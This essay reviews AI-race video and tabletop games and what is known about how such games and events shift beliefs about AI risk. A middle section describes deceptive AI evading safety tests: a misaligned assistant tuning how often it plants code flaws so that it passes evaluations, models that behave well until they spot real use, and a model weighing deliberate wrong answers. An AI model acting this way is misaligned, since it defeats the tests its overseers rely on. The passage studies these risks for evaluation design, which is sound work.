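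The first release had only one of two planned story arcs. The second, which deals with alignment, came out on 31 March. It has 12 research milestones, and the player must balance four alignment scores to make the AI helpful, honest and harmless. The player also decides how much autonomy to give the AI, up to complete freedom, and responds to ethical dilemmas, alignment incidents and moratoriums on research.

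This arc has 15 endings, which depend on the player's alignment progress and management style. A player of the earlier version counted five. The update also added 16 achievements to track progress towards the endings. A player who wants to see every ending presumably has to be reckless on purpose at some point, so players' choices on later runs are weak evidence of what they believe.

So for the first month, players could enjoy the race without seeing most of the harm it might cause. The first arc included choices about safety and the origin of data, but its main danger was running out of money. One player who finished both arcs found the second much easier because many of the new research projects gave the company a boost. If players find it easier to keep the AI aligned than to keep the start-up solvent, the game may leave them less worried about how hard alignment is than they were before.

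In *Project Basilisk*, a run can end in bankruptcy, defeat by a rival, or AGI. After a loss, the player can start again with bonuses, a mechanic known as prestige in incremental games. On the page monocular set up for the game on itch.io, a games site, one player wrote that the game gets more enjoyable once you learn that bankruptcy is "a feature not a failure".

Falling behind is much less serious in a game because players can restart. One Project Basilisk player advised restarting as soon as a rival pulls ahead, since catching up is impossible. A real company can't start again, which is a large part of why a desperate gamble is attractive.

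### AI Lab and the length of a turn

AI Lab is shorter and unfinished. Its maker, a professor of AI and machine learning, announced it on 15 April 2026 with the first of five planned phases. That phase takes 20 to 45 minutes to play. The player buys computing power, trains models and sells the results. Alignment decays over time, and if the player neglects it, revenue collapses and the game ends. The maker hasn't said how many endings the full game will have.

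According to the page for *AI Lab*, rivals will overtake a player who builds too slowly, but the maker plans to add rival labs only in the second phase. For now, the pressure comes from the need to earn money. Misalignment also quickly hurts the company that caused it, so even a selfish company would invest in alignment, just as it would fix a broken product. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the danger arises because cutting safety helps a team win. A player can learn from *AI Lab*'s first phase that neglecting alignment is bad for business, but not why companies that know this might neglect it anyway.

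In AI Magnate, another small game, the player has from 2015 to 2030 to reach AGI before two rival labs do. According to IncrementalDB's *AI Magnate*, the company's safety record is one of five parts of the final score. A player can therefore make up for a poor safety record with good profits, whereas in The Choice Before Us no amount of money makes up for a catastrophe.

The games also divide time differently. *AI Magnate* charges the player's costs every month. *AI CEO* has yearly turns from 2025 to 2045 and displays existential risk, which starts at 5%. Future Shock's *Contested Capacity* (2026) has ten half-year turns against a scripted rival, and the solvent company with the highest financial value wins. No game seems to use quarters, although listed companies report to investors quarterly.

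The length of a turn affects how much caution seems to slow the player down. A six-month safety test would use up one of the ten turns in a game like Contested Capacity. In a game with yearly turns, the same test could fit within one turn and cause no delay.

### Who leaves and who finishes

Project Basilisk's designer has published figures showing that nearly two-thirds of players left the first version in less than five minutes. After 24 hours, fewer than 1% had finished.

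The second figure makes the game look a little worse than it was, because some of the people who hadn't finished after a day were still playing, and the completion rate rose slowly over the following days. The designer had planned for about 80 minutes of play, and many people needed several attempts. One player won on about the fifth, and another gave up after the fourth. IncrementalDB lists the playing time of *Project Basilisk* as 5 to 10 hours.

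The play counts on galaxy.click also suggest a small group of dedicated players. A commenter quoted the first set of figures below, and the second comes from the listing as it stood on 19 June:

| | 6 March 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | 565 | 1,901 |
| Total hours | 496 | 1,658 |
| Average minutes per play | 53 | 52 |

If each play was a different person and two-thirds of them always left within five minutes, the remaining third must have played for almost two and a half hours on average. That is longer than the 100 minutes the designer now gives for an ideal run. This estimate is rough because the share of early leavers probably fell after the designer improved the opening.

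Ratings split in a similar way. The first ones were mostly one star, but four- and five-star ratings followed, and few players gave two or three stars. By 19 June the average on galaxy.click was 3.3 stars from 70 ratings. On itch.io it was 4.4 in June, but from only ten ratings.

Players may give a game a low rating for reasons other than its message. The most popular comments include complaints about a confusing start and slow pace, and one developer thought the AI-written code had got out of control. A donor to p(Doom)1 warned its maker that gamers react strongly against AI-generated content, which could also lower ratings.

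The designer then looked at where players gave up. Nearly half of those who quit had clicked around for a while and seemed confused, so they had wanted to play. The designer built a proper tutorial for them. Most new players took it, and they finished the game four times as often as those who skipped it.

The tutorial probably helped, but this comparison can't show how much, because people willing to sit through a tutorial may also be more willing to finish the game. Suppose the tutorial has no effect, and 20% of keen players finish while nobody else does. If 40% of those who take the tutorial are keen, compared with 10% of those who skip it, 8% of the first group will finish and 2% of the second, a fourfold difference. Giving the tutorial to a random half of new players would have shown how much it helped.

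The designer also found that completion depended heavily on which website had sent the players. Players from sites whose users liked odd, experimental games got much further than those who expected an ordinary clicking game.

### Asking only the finishers

A survey on the final screen, meant to test whether such a game changes beliefs, would reach only the self-selected few who finish. They like difficult games with a lot of text, and many were probably interested in AI already.

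Surveying only the people who finish a game can overstate its effect on players' beliefs. Suppose 1,000 people start a game and 50 finish, and the finishers raise their estimate of the risk from AI by an average of 20 percentage points. If the other 950 don't change their views, the average change among everyone who started is one point, a twentieth of what the survey would show. Asking finishers the same questions before they play would account for differences in their starting beliefs, but they might still be easier to persuade than those who left.

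Some players who quit may shift away from the view the game promotes. A player who goes bankrupt four times without understanding why could decide that people who worry about AI make bad games. p(Doom)1's maker lists a version of this as a risk of that project. A survey on the final screen could not detect it, because these players never get that far.

A fair test would randomly assign people to play the AI game or an unrelated one, then question everyone, including those who quit. If people's answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 25 points, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point average effect, but only about 25 in each for a 20-point effect. Project Basilisk had fewer than 2,000 plays in its first three and a half months, far too few to detect a one-point effect reliably.

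Tabletop exercises largely avoid this problem, because people who have agreed to spend four hours in a room with a dozen colleagues seldom leave early. Selection happens before the exercise instead, when organisers choose whom to invite and some invitees decline.

Comments are an even narrower source than a survey of finishers. In March, one player wrote that Project Basilisk had prompted them to look seriously at the current state of AI, and that the results were frightening. This is good evidence that the game can have such an effect, but it doesn't show how common the effect is, since most of the hundreds of people who left in the first few minutes wrote nothing.

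### Meaning before fun

Project Basilisk's designer started with twelve core values and cut them to one: the mechanics are the message. The designer wanted players to discover the moral through what they do, not what the game tells them. A fallback rule settled conflicts by ranking meaning first, then education, balance and fun.

The early figures tested this ranking. Many players left before reading the first line of guidance, and the designer felt a strong urge to win them over. Winning them over would have meant simplifying the mechanics until nobody needed to understand them, and softening the conflict between safety and speed until no choice was hard and no player could lose.

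The designer refused for two main reasons. The changes would have defeated the game's purpose, because a player who never has to give anything up can't feel the pressure an AI company is under. They would also have improved only what was easy to measure, such as completion rates and playing time, and made worse what those metrics don't capture, which was the game's realism, its educational value and the anxiety it was meant to cause. The designer recognised this as the same trade-off that players face in the game, and decided to make the game as good as possible for the people it could reach.

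This is a reasonable defence of the hard choices, but it doesn't cover everything that drove people away. One player said that losing seemed random. Another found that expanding after the first funding round was a trap that ruined the company much later. If those players learned anything, it was mostly about cash flow, not the AI race. When a game makes its point through its mechanics, poor balance changes that point, so balance can't simply rank below education.

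The designer did make the game easier. Besides the tutorial, updates lowered the cost of early research, let players speed up time and added a guided mode for beginners. None of this removed the conflict between safety and speed. *recursion::alignment*, another game about a small AI lab, seems to reflect the same concern about beginners, since its first question for playtesters is whether they understood what to do in the first five minutes.

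Making these games fun is hard. In *ai safety the hypothetical video game*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone with no experience making games proposed one about an AI company to frighten the public into action. A developer replied that they had built four prototypes of a similar game and none felt fun. Another doubted that anyone could polish such a game enough for it to spread widely before progress in AI made it obsolete.

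A short game may reach more people. SirloinFarm's *Singularity Inc* fits rival labs and a global risk level into a card game that takes a few minutes. Whether it is better than Project Basilisk depends on how many people finish each game and how much it changes their beliefs. If 10,000 people start a demanding game, 1% finish and each finisher's estimate moves by 20 points, the total is 2,000 points. If the same number start a simple game and 30% finish, each finisher's estimate would need to move by only two-thirds of a point to match that total. Nobody has measured the completion rate or the change in players' estimates for any of these games.

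## Hidden risk and test results that flatter the player

The games described so far hide rivals' plans, secret research or the cause of a crisis. Few hide whether an AI company's own AI is safe, which is what matters most to the company. Real developers try to check this with evaluations, which test an AI system's abilities or behaviour. Sometimes the results are flattering, meaning they make the system look safer than it is.

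Showing players the AI's true safety teaches them that a company can find out how safe its AI is just by running tests. But if players see flattering results and the game then ends in disaster, they may decide that the designer cheated and learn nothing about real tests.

The table below shows where each game leaves its players uncertain. It adds Jack Stennett's *AI Governance Strategy Game*, in which the player picks policies to get humanity safely through a race to AGI.

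| Game | One turn | What players can't see | What decides whether the AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Launch Game | 1 year | Rivals' Power, secret launches, companies' true Safety | A die roll against the winning program's Safety |
| Intelligence Rising | 2 years | Rivals' secret moves | Usually a die roll, which facilitators handle differently |
| AI 2027 exercise | A few months | Presumably the AI's values, except to the person playing it | A dice roll at the start |
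| RAND's "Day After" exercises | One stage of a crisis | The cause of the crisis, or whether a claim is true | A script |
| The Choice Before Us | No fixed turns | How far the AI has gone wrong, apart from hints on the screen | The program |
| Project Basilisk | No fixed turns | How fast rivals will move | The program, using four alignment scores and the player's choices |
| AI Lab | No fixed turns | Nothing that its maker mentions | The program; alignment decays if the player neglects it |
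| Contrary Research Retreat | About 6 months | Other teams' scores and secret aims | A language model acting as game master |
| AI Governance Strategy Game | None; the player chooses once | Only the random draws | The world the player picks, plus a simulation |

Most of these games never mislead players about safety. Under the rules in *Press your luck*, a company in the AI Launch Game may announce less Safety than it has but never more, so it can't appear safer than it is. *all updates for Project Basilisk* describes four alignment scores for the player to balance, and in *AI Lab* the player has to keep topping up alignment. In both games alignment resembles maintenance, and a player who keeps up with it has little reason to doubt that the AI is aligned.

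There is some evidence that players resent hidden quantities. On motion-cactus's page for Project Basilisk, a player who had finished the game complained that they had no scale for the rivals' lead and were racing a clock "you can't quantify". The complaint was about rivals and money, not test results, but a hidden alignment score could easily provoke the same reaction.

### Four passes in a row

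This example uses made-up numbers to show how far a flattering test result can mislead a player. Each turn lasts three months, and the player tests the AI once per turn. Before the game starts, the program secretly sets alignment to easy or hard, with equal odds. If alignment is easy, the AI passes each test 95% of the time. If it is hard, the AI still passes 80% of the time, because it behaves well during tests.

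The AI passes four tests in a row with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.815, if alignment is easy, and 0.8⁴, or 0.410, if it is hard. Since the two cases were equally likely at the start, the chance that alignment is hard after four passes is 0.410 / (0.410 + 0.815), about 33.5%.

Another player might expect a badly aligned AI to misbehave as openly in a test as anywhere else, and so to pass only 30% of the time. For this player, the probability of four passes if alignment is hard is only 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. The same calculation then gives a 1% chance that alignment is hard.

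| Tests passed | Chance of "hard" if hard cases pass 80% | Chance of "hard" if hard cases pass 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45.7% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 37.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 1.0% |

The player then deploys the AI. Suppose each quarter after that carries a 1% risk of disaster if alignment is easy and a 10% risk if it is hard. Over eight quarters, the risk comes to 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, in the easy case and 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, in the hard one. Weighting these by the chance of each case gives a true risk of about 24%. The player who trusts the tests too much believes it is about 8%.

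This mistake can change the player's decision, depending on the alternative to deploying. Deploying gives a 76% chance of getting through the eight quarters, but the trusting player believes the chance is 92%. If waiting would let a careful rival win, and the player considers that outcome 80% as good as winning safely, the player should wait but will deploy. A player who considers a rival's victory much worse than that would deploy either way.

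A failed test is much stronger evidence than a pass. At the start of the game, one pass lowers the chance of "hard" from 50% to 46%, but one failure raises it to 80%. Even after four passes, a failure on the fifth test doubles the chance from 33.5% to 67%, so a player would be wrong to see four passes out of five as a good record.

The ending of a single game is a poor guide to the hidden risk. About three-quarters of the players who deploy after four passes get through all eight quarters, and they may well conclude that the tests were right. About a fifth of the disasters happen to players whose AI was easy to align and who were just unlucky.

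### Why a dangerous AI might pass

The example assumes that a badly aligned AI does better in tests than in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that does so on purpose. In the paper's scenario, a company has a new coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned assistant would like to slip security flaws into its code. The company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if none reveals a deliberate flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times.

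Someone who trusts tests treats the AI like a machine with a fixed fault rate. If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw 1% of the time whatever the situation, it would almost never pass 1,000 tests in a row, and the odds that a system with a clean record was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

An assistant that plans ahead would choose how often to insert flaws. If it can't tell a test from real work, it must behave the same way in both. Inserting flaws more often gains it more after deployment but makes it more likely to be caught beforehand. In the simplest version, where the assistant gains nothing from honest work, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it will insert about ten flaws after deployment. An assistant that recognises every test can pass them all and do what it likes after deployment.

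| Misaligned assistant | Chance it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed flaw rate of 1% | 0.004% | Below 1 in 20,000 |
| Chooses its rate but can't spot tests | 37% | 27% |
| Spots every test | 100% | 50% |

The paper also covers an assistant that usually can't tell testing from real use but sometimes sees something that could only occur in real use. If such moments are common enough, its best plan is to behave well until one arrives. Then no amount of testing reveals anything. This matters for a game because most players will assume that another quarter of testing will tell them something. Even in the quarterly example, where each pass gives a little information, it would take 27 passes in a row, or almost seven years, to bring the chance of "hard" below 1%.

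An AI can look better in tests than it really is without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues recall a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping an object. In another experiment, researchers tried to remove digital organisms that copied themselves too fast, but the organisms that survived slowed down only during the checks.

Language models can also reason about the test itself. In one case from the same paper, Claude 3.7 had documents stating that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It considered giving wrong answers on purpose, decided that this was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. By late 2026, testers were finding that leading models often suspected they were being tested, so it is realistic for a game to make good test results mean less than they seem to.

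But a model that suspects it is being tested may behave exactly as it would have anyway. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that studies haven't shown deployed models to have lasting aims incompatible with human safety. In staged tests, though, models have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction. A game in which every AI turned out to be scheming over the long term would go well beyond this evidence. Starting with even odds of "easy" and "hard" is also a design choice, and nobody knows the right figure.

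Some researchers expect the problem to be manageable, because companies will always be able to make tests look like real use, or because tools that examine a model's internal workings will expose deception. Others think no test will work on a superintelligent AI, and that better testing creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the optimistic view speculation about how future methods will perform on future systems, and the evidence for the pessimistic view far from conclusive. They also caution against treating results about a simple model as results about the world, and the same caution applies to players.

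### Clues that a careful player could catch

A disaster feels fairer if the player could have seen it coming. The misbehaving interface in Nick's *The Choice Before Us* gives some warning. *ai safety the hypothetical video game* proposes problems that emerge slowly. For example, the company's chatbot might tell someone to hurt themselves, its driverless car might head into oncoming traffic, or its staff might ignore signs that the AI has learned to deceive.

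Clues work best if they are informative but not decisive. In the quarterly example, suppose an odd entry appears in the AI's logs in 30% of quarters if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy, regardless of the test results. A player who has seen four passes and two odd entries should put the chance of "hard" at about 73%. With four passes and no odd entries, the chance is about 16%. A player who never opens the logs stays at 33.5%, and can see after a disaster which clues they missed.

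If a clue appeared in every hard game and never in an easy one, players would learn to carry on until they saw it. That could be the worst lesson to teach, since a real company might get no warning. The on-screen glitches in The Choice Before Us have a milder form of this problem, because a deceptive AI would have every reason to hide them.

### Better tests at a price

Players could also pay for a test that the AI is less likely to recognise. In the example, a badly aligned AI would pass 80% of its tests if it recognised about 71% of them, behaved perfectly in those, and passed 30% of the rest. If it could never recognise the tests, it would fail 70% of them.

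After four ordinary passes, one pass on such a test would lower the chance that alignment is hard from 33.5% to about 14%. Getting the same drop from ordinary tests would take about seven more passes. The risk over eight quarters would fall from 24% to between 14% and 15%, and nearly half of the remaining risk would come from cases where alignment is easy.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* offers a model for these tests. In it, a developer simulates a task similar to the real one and restricts the AI's memory, so that it doesn't know whether, or how often, it has done the task before. Developers can do this because they can copy a system or reset it to an earlier state.

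The lesson depends on what players must give up to run the better test. If they give up nothing, they will all run it and the dilemma disappears. If the test takes two quarters while a rival is one quarter behind, they have to decide how much the information is worth, and the race discourages them from testing. The audit variant of the AI Launch Game uses this tradeoff, since players who vote for an audit give up a year's progress. But that audit reveals the exact truth, whereas a better test would still sometimes be wrong.

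### Letting a person do the deceiving

Players may object less to a false test result if it comes from an opponent, just as poker players accept bluffing as part of the game. If the person playing the AI can decide how it behaves in tests, the designer doesn't need to rig them. In the AI 2027 exercise, Adler played an AI that put its own survival first, which gave it an obvious reason to look harmless.

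*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026) develops a similar idea. Its author, a game designer, had attended a Berkeley trial of The Endgame, D. Scott Phoenix's role-playing war game for about 40 people, three of whom played the AI. The author proposes a version in which each model earns money for the company that builds it but may turn out to be dangerous. The AI's players start out mostly watching, gain abilities as the models improve, and keep their real capabilities private. The author's reason is that people fear a misaligned superintelligence largely because it could sneak up on them.

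At the trial, some players weren't sure whether "the AI" was a superintelligence acting on its own or people misusing a powerful model. This uncertainty probably teaches nothing. It differs from not knowing whether the AI is lying to them, which players can enjoy only if they know there is an AI that might lie.

The author also suggests that the game masters could run the AI safety organisations and set benchmarks. Players would then probably trust the results, because game masters normally tell them the truth about the world. So that the AI's players could still bluff, the game master could ask them how they would respond to each test and pass on only the answer.

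This approach needs a group and someone willing to play the villain, and the quality of the deception depends on that person's acting. A solo browser game has to use odds instead.

### After the game, and the next one

Many designers will want to reveal the hidden state at the end so players can compare it with what they believed. *Contrary Research Retreat* already does this with the teams' private scores and secret objectives. For test results, though, announcing that alignment was hard isn't enough, because players who lost will find clues everywhere in hindsight and those who won will rarely ask whether they were lucky.

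A closing screen would be more useful if it showed winners how other players' games turned out, which they can't learn from their own game. Out of 100 games that follow the quarterly rules, about 61 AIs pass all four tests, and about 20 of those 61 are hard to align. If all 61 players deploy, roughly 15 meet with disaster and 46 don't, but 9 of those 46 also had a badly aligned AI.

Drawing new hidden values for each run serves the same purpose more slowly. If the AI were always misaligned, players would find out in their first game or from someone else's comments, and clean test results would no longer mislead them. With new values each time, about one run in five combines hard alignment with four clean passes. Someone who plays ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one such run, but may not learn the odds from it.

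Repeated play suits a browser game because solo players restart readily. A group that has spent an afternoon on a tabletop exercise will seldom come back nine more times, so the facilitator could use the debriefing to describe how other groups' games went. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* points out that once the framework exists, game masters can change the starting conditions and the numbers. Doing so would give different groups different hidden worlds to compare.

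### Choosing the world openly

In Stennett's game, the player sets the difficulty at the start by answering the question "which world are we in?", so the game can't be accused of trickery. The player then chooses how many resources world leaders have committed, an overall strategy, and a set of institutions, laws and technical controls. The program applies bonuses and penalties for policies that help or hinder each other, and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which plays out the same choices many times with different random draws.

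The worlds are named after famous figures in the AI debate. In *Playing At Saving the World*, Stennett reports that one set of policies had a 0% chance of success in "Yudkowsky World", named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Stennett invites players who think things will probably work out to try hardly any regulation in the mode named after Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who doubts such warnings.

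The game began as a side project to sort AI governance proposals into categories, and Claude Code wrote the first version in about ten minutes. Stennett says it captures few of the real difficulties. One reader asked whether the political cost of each policy followed any system or was "just based on vibes".

When players choose the world openly, they can't complain that the game hid the danger from them. Two people who disagree about a global ban on advanced AI can also each pick a world, then swap, and find out whether they disagree about policy or only about how dangerous AI is.

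But the player always knows which world it is, whereas real governments have to act without knowing. Nothing is hidden, so there are no test results to misread. A small change would bring the uncertainty back. The player could say how likely each world is and choose policies before the program draws a world at random using those odds. Someone who gives "Yudkowsky World" a 20% chance would then need policies that are tolerable in the other worlds too.

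### A score that nobody can fake

Contrary Research's game handles alignment very differently. One of its five teams plays Prometheus, a safety-first company that is running out of money. The team's role sheet, *Prometheus AI*, gives it an Alignment Quality score that starts at 75 out of 100. The sheet calls this score "The one metric you can't fake" and defines it as the actual safety of the company's deployed systems.

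The Prometheus team has a reliable score for alignment, which real companies lack and would very much like to have. This is hard to reconcile with the game's own storyline, in which people discover in late 2027 that the most advanced AI has been scheming against its creators while appearing compliant. If they had a reliable score, the discovery would not be a surprise.

The team playing OpenBrain, the market leader, has no such measure. Contrary Research scores it on its capability lead, revenue, freedom from regulation and ability to keep its staff. This is closer to a real company's position, because the scores don't show the danger. But the team with the highest combined score wins, so OpenBrain's players may take the lack of an alignment score to mean that alignment is someone else's job.

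The reliable score is still useful because it removes one difficulty and lets players concentrate on another. Prometheus needs more than $5 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027 to avoid restructuring, and it becomes irrelevant if its technology falls too far behind OpenBrain's. Its players know how safe their systems are and must decide whether they can keep them that way under these pressures. Some companies may face the same choice even with excellent tests.

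The game master, a language model, also updates the score after each round based on what the teams write. If it gives higher scores for persuasive descriptions, the score may be easier to fake than it appears from the role sheet.

The game could include flattering test results with little change, since it already keeps each team's scores private until the end. The game master could show the Prometheus team a measured alignment score during play and hide the true score until the end. If the team saw 75 throughout and then learned that the true score was 50, they could discuss the difference.

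The simulation in which AI models play the companies is even more transparent, since those companies always tell each other the truth about their actions. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, which describes this simulation, reports that more communication led to more cooperation. It suggests testing what happens when players can deceive each other or can't see everything, and running games of 10 to 50 turns.

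### Is a rigged game propaganda?

A designer could make players afraid of almost anything by hiding a danger, showing them reassuring test results and then destroying their world. The same trick would work in a game about vaccines or nuclear power. A designer who wanted people to relax about AI could instead show alarming test results and then let everything turn out well.

Some designers are open about wanting to persuade. The Effective Altruism Forum proposal is meant to raise the public's estimate of the chance of doom, and most of its endings would be apocalyptic. *Making and meeting Moloch* recalls that one critic found Project Basilisk "oddly cruel". Flattering results make this objection more serious than for an ordinary bleak game, because players who fail to foresee the disaster may feel personally proved wrong when they only misjudged a number the designer had set.

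The best reply is that the designer can publish the odds and let players change them. For the quarterly example, the disputed assumptions fit in a small table. It gives the risk of disaster over the eight quarters after four clean passes:

| How often a hard case passes a test | "Hard" starts at 20% | "Hard" starts at 50% | "Hard" starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 27% |
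| 80% | 13% | 24% | 41% |
| 95% | 18% | 32% | 47% |

In the top row, players learn enough from the tests that it hardly matters whether they began as optimists or pessimists. In the bottom row, a badly aligned AI passes as often as a good one, so players learn nothing from the tests and their conclusions depend entirely on their starting opinions. Two people who disagree about whether to deploy can use the table to find out whether they disagree about AI or about tests. A game that used the assumptions in one cell and hid the rest could be accused of propaganda. Letting players try the other cells would make it closer to an argument they could check.

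Publishing the odds beforehand need not spoil the game. Card players know what is in the deck and still don't know what their opponent holds. But players who have read the 80% figure can calculate the risk, so the game tests their reasoning rather than their assumptions about how a dangerous AI behaves. A designer interested in how test results can flatter players probably wants to expose those assumptions. A fair compromise would be to warn players at the start that tests may mislead in some games, and to give the exact odds at the end.

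Stennett has put the game's code online for anyone to reuse and improve, which is more than most designers do. But few players will read the code. A results screen showing how the same decisions would have turned out under other assumptions would reach more of them.

Disclosing a game's numbers to players is honest, but it doesn't make the numbers right. Nobody has measured how often a dangerously misaligned frontier model would pass its safety tests, so a designer who picks 80% is guessing. A facilitator could secretly give two groups different pass rates, then bring the groups together for the debriefing. Players who had seen the same four clean tests but reached opposite endings would have good reason to ask where the numbers came from.

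## What has been measured about beliefs on AI risk

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published figures on how a game about the AI race changes players' beliefs about takeoff speed, alignment difficulty or the danger from AI in general. Intelligence Rising's makers have promised to publish some. The closest published evidence comes from a public lecture, a long structured debate, and games whose designers measured something else.

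### Surveys without published results

According to CSER, the Intelligence Rising team surveys players before and after an exercise, observes them during play and collects the facilitator's assessment. CSER also says that publications will follow "shortly". In their 2024 preprint about the 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues named Lara Mani, a member of the game's team, as the leader of a separate evaluation. In the 2025 journal version, they wrote that this work was still under way and that the results would follow "in due course". The results don't appear to have been published since.

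The team may have a useful amount of data. CSER gives the usual group size as 4 to 12, so 43 games would have had between 172 and 516 players. But the players' surveys may have gaps, as the facilitators' forms did.

The first purpose CSER lists for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams and students. The surveys could show whether the game has this effect.

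The surveys could also test two of the facilitators' impressions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that living through a scenario often conveys the size and speed of possible changes better than abstract discussion does. To test this, they would need a second group that heard the same material as a talk. The facilitators also have the impression that players become less sure of their views. To test that, the surveys would have to ask about confidence, because a player can give the same estimate twice and be much less sure of it the second time.

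The year of each session also matters. The facilitators noticed that players knew more about AI risk over the years, so someone who played in 2024 had probably already heard arguments that were new to a player in 2020. If the game had a large effect on early players and almost none on later ones, an average over all the years would not show the difference.

The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences similarly planned to interview players of its megagame, a role-play with many teams at once, and report how their understanding of AI ethics had changed.

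### Games that measured something else

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han recorded people's choices but not their beliefs about real AI. Players also had little to form beliefs about within the game, because they could see both sides' progress, payoffs and accumulated risk throughout.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* does show that such a study is affordable online. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, so the participants had not sought out a game about AI. A study of the same size (338 people) in which half played the race and half played an unrelated game would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 7.6 percentage points between the groups. This assumes, as before, that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If people's answers before and after play were strongly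 correlated (0.8), adjusting for the earlier answers would reduce the detectable difference to about 4.6 points.

A study of a party game about AI image generators comes closer to measuring beliefs. In *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025), ten groups of three played six seven-minute rounds. Before and after the game, every player answered seven open questions about how image generators behave, such as how they represent social and cultural elements. The researchers classified the answers as showing accurate, flawed or no understanding.

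They could do this because anyone can run an image generator and see what it produces. The same method would work for a race game's factual content but not for its assumptions about takeoff.

### Nineteen leaders of the animal movement

In September 2025, Sentient Futures brought 19 leaders of animal organisations to Warsaw for a three-hour, four-round wargame adapted from the AI 2027 exercise. The organisers chose people who could influence the movement's direction and matched them by expertise to roles in governments, AI labs, meat companies, alternative-protein companies, advocacy groups, foundations and the media.

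The story began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for raising caged chickens in China and parts of Africa. The US government banned cultivated meat in the first round. After the second round, the players learned that American labs had built AGI. A strike by vegan employees at an AI company worked briefly, until AGI made the strikers replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. Campaigns in Africa against the Chinese chicken had little effect because it was cheap and available. By the end, the United States and China were close to a world war, and hardly anyone paid attention to animals.

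Sentient Futures reports no survey figures. It collected comments afterwards and published a selection in paraphrase. Several concerned what the players would do differently:

- One thought the animal organisations had been badly underprepared and should have worked out a strategy before the game.
- Another wanted the movement to stop relying on what had worked over the past ten years and look for what would work in the next five.
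- A third saw room for more cooperation with livestock technology companies on reducing suffering, but found it unsatisfying to depend on that alone.

The organisers drew their own lessons, such as building relationships with AI companies and preparing for sudden large donations from those companies' employees. If they ran the game again, they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

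One participant did report coming to believe that the time left to influence the future for animals was running out quickly. Among the Warsaw comments, this is the closest to a shift in beliefs about takeoff speed. But the game allowed only two rounds before AGI, so it was very unlikely to leave the participant thinking there was plenty of time.

Another found it striking that two versions of the game had ended the same way, with the great powers on the brink of war and animals forgotten. Both versions used the race built into the AI 2027 exercise, so the second ending adds little evidence beyond the first.

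The comments are more useful as evidence about plans. The players run organisations, and Sentient Futures could ask them a year later whether they had changed their budgets, hired different people or written the missing strategy. Their answers would show whether the game had any lasting effect, even if nobody could tell whether the new plans were better.

### An hour at Harvard

The best before-and-after figures on AI risk come from a book event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to the same questions before and after hearing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked with Kestin for about 35. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better because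 they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares asked attendees to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 people at the event, 129 answered beforehand and 113 answered afterward. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

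The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. If each range is counted as its midpoint, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down, and 61% chose the same range both times. The median rose more than the mean because it can only move by a whole range at a time, and only a few people had to cross 60% to move it.

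The ranges also hide some changes and exaggerate others. Someone who went from 41% to 59% would show no change, while someone who went from 59% to 61% would appear to have moved by 20 points.

How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
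| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The expert row depends on two people who lowered their answers, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. The decline from newcomers to the very familiar is better supported. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just heard an unexpected argument might have felt less well informed than they had an hour earlier. That could have put some people who changed their minds into the rows for lower familiarity.

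The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, believe their players become less confident. A talk that argues for one conclusion may well leave people more confident than a game in which everyone's plans go wrong, but nobody has compared the two with the same questions.

### Other explanations for the change

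The audience was clearly self-selected, since people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median was 50% even before the talk. When researchers asked AI scientists a similar question in 2023, without the clause about unimpeded companies, the median was 5%. The audience's change may still have been real, but people who would never have come might not change in the same way.

The 40 people who answered only the first survey add to the problem, because those who left early or ignored the second may have been the least impressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about 4.4 points, not 6.4.

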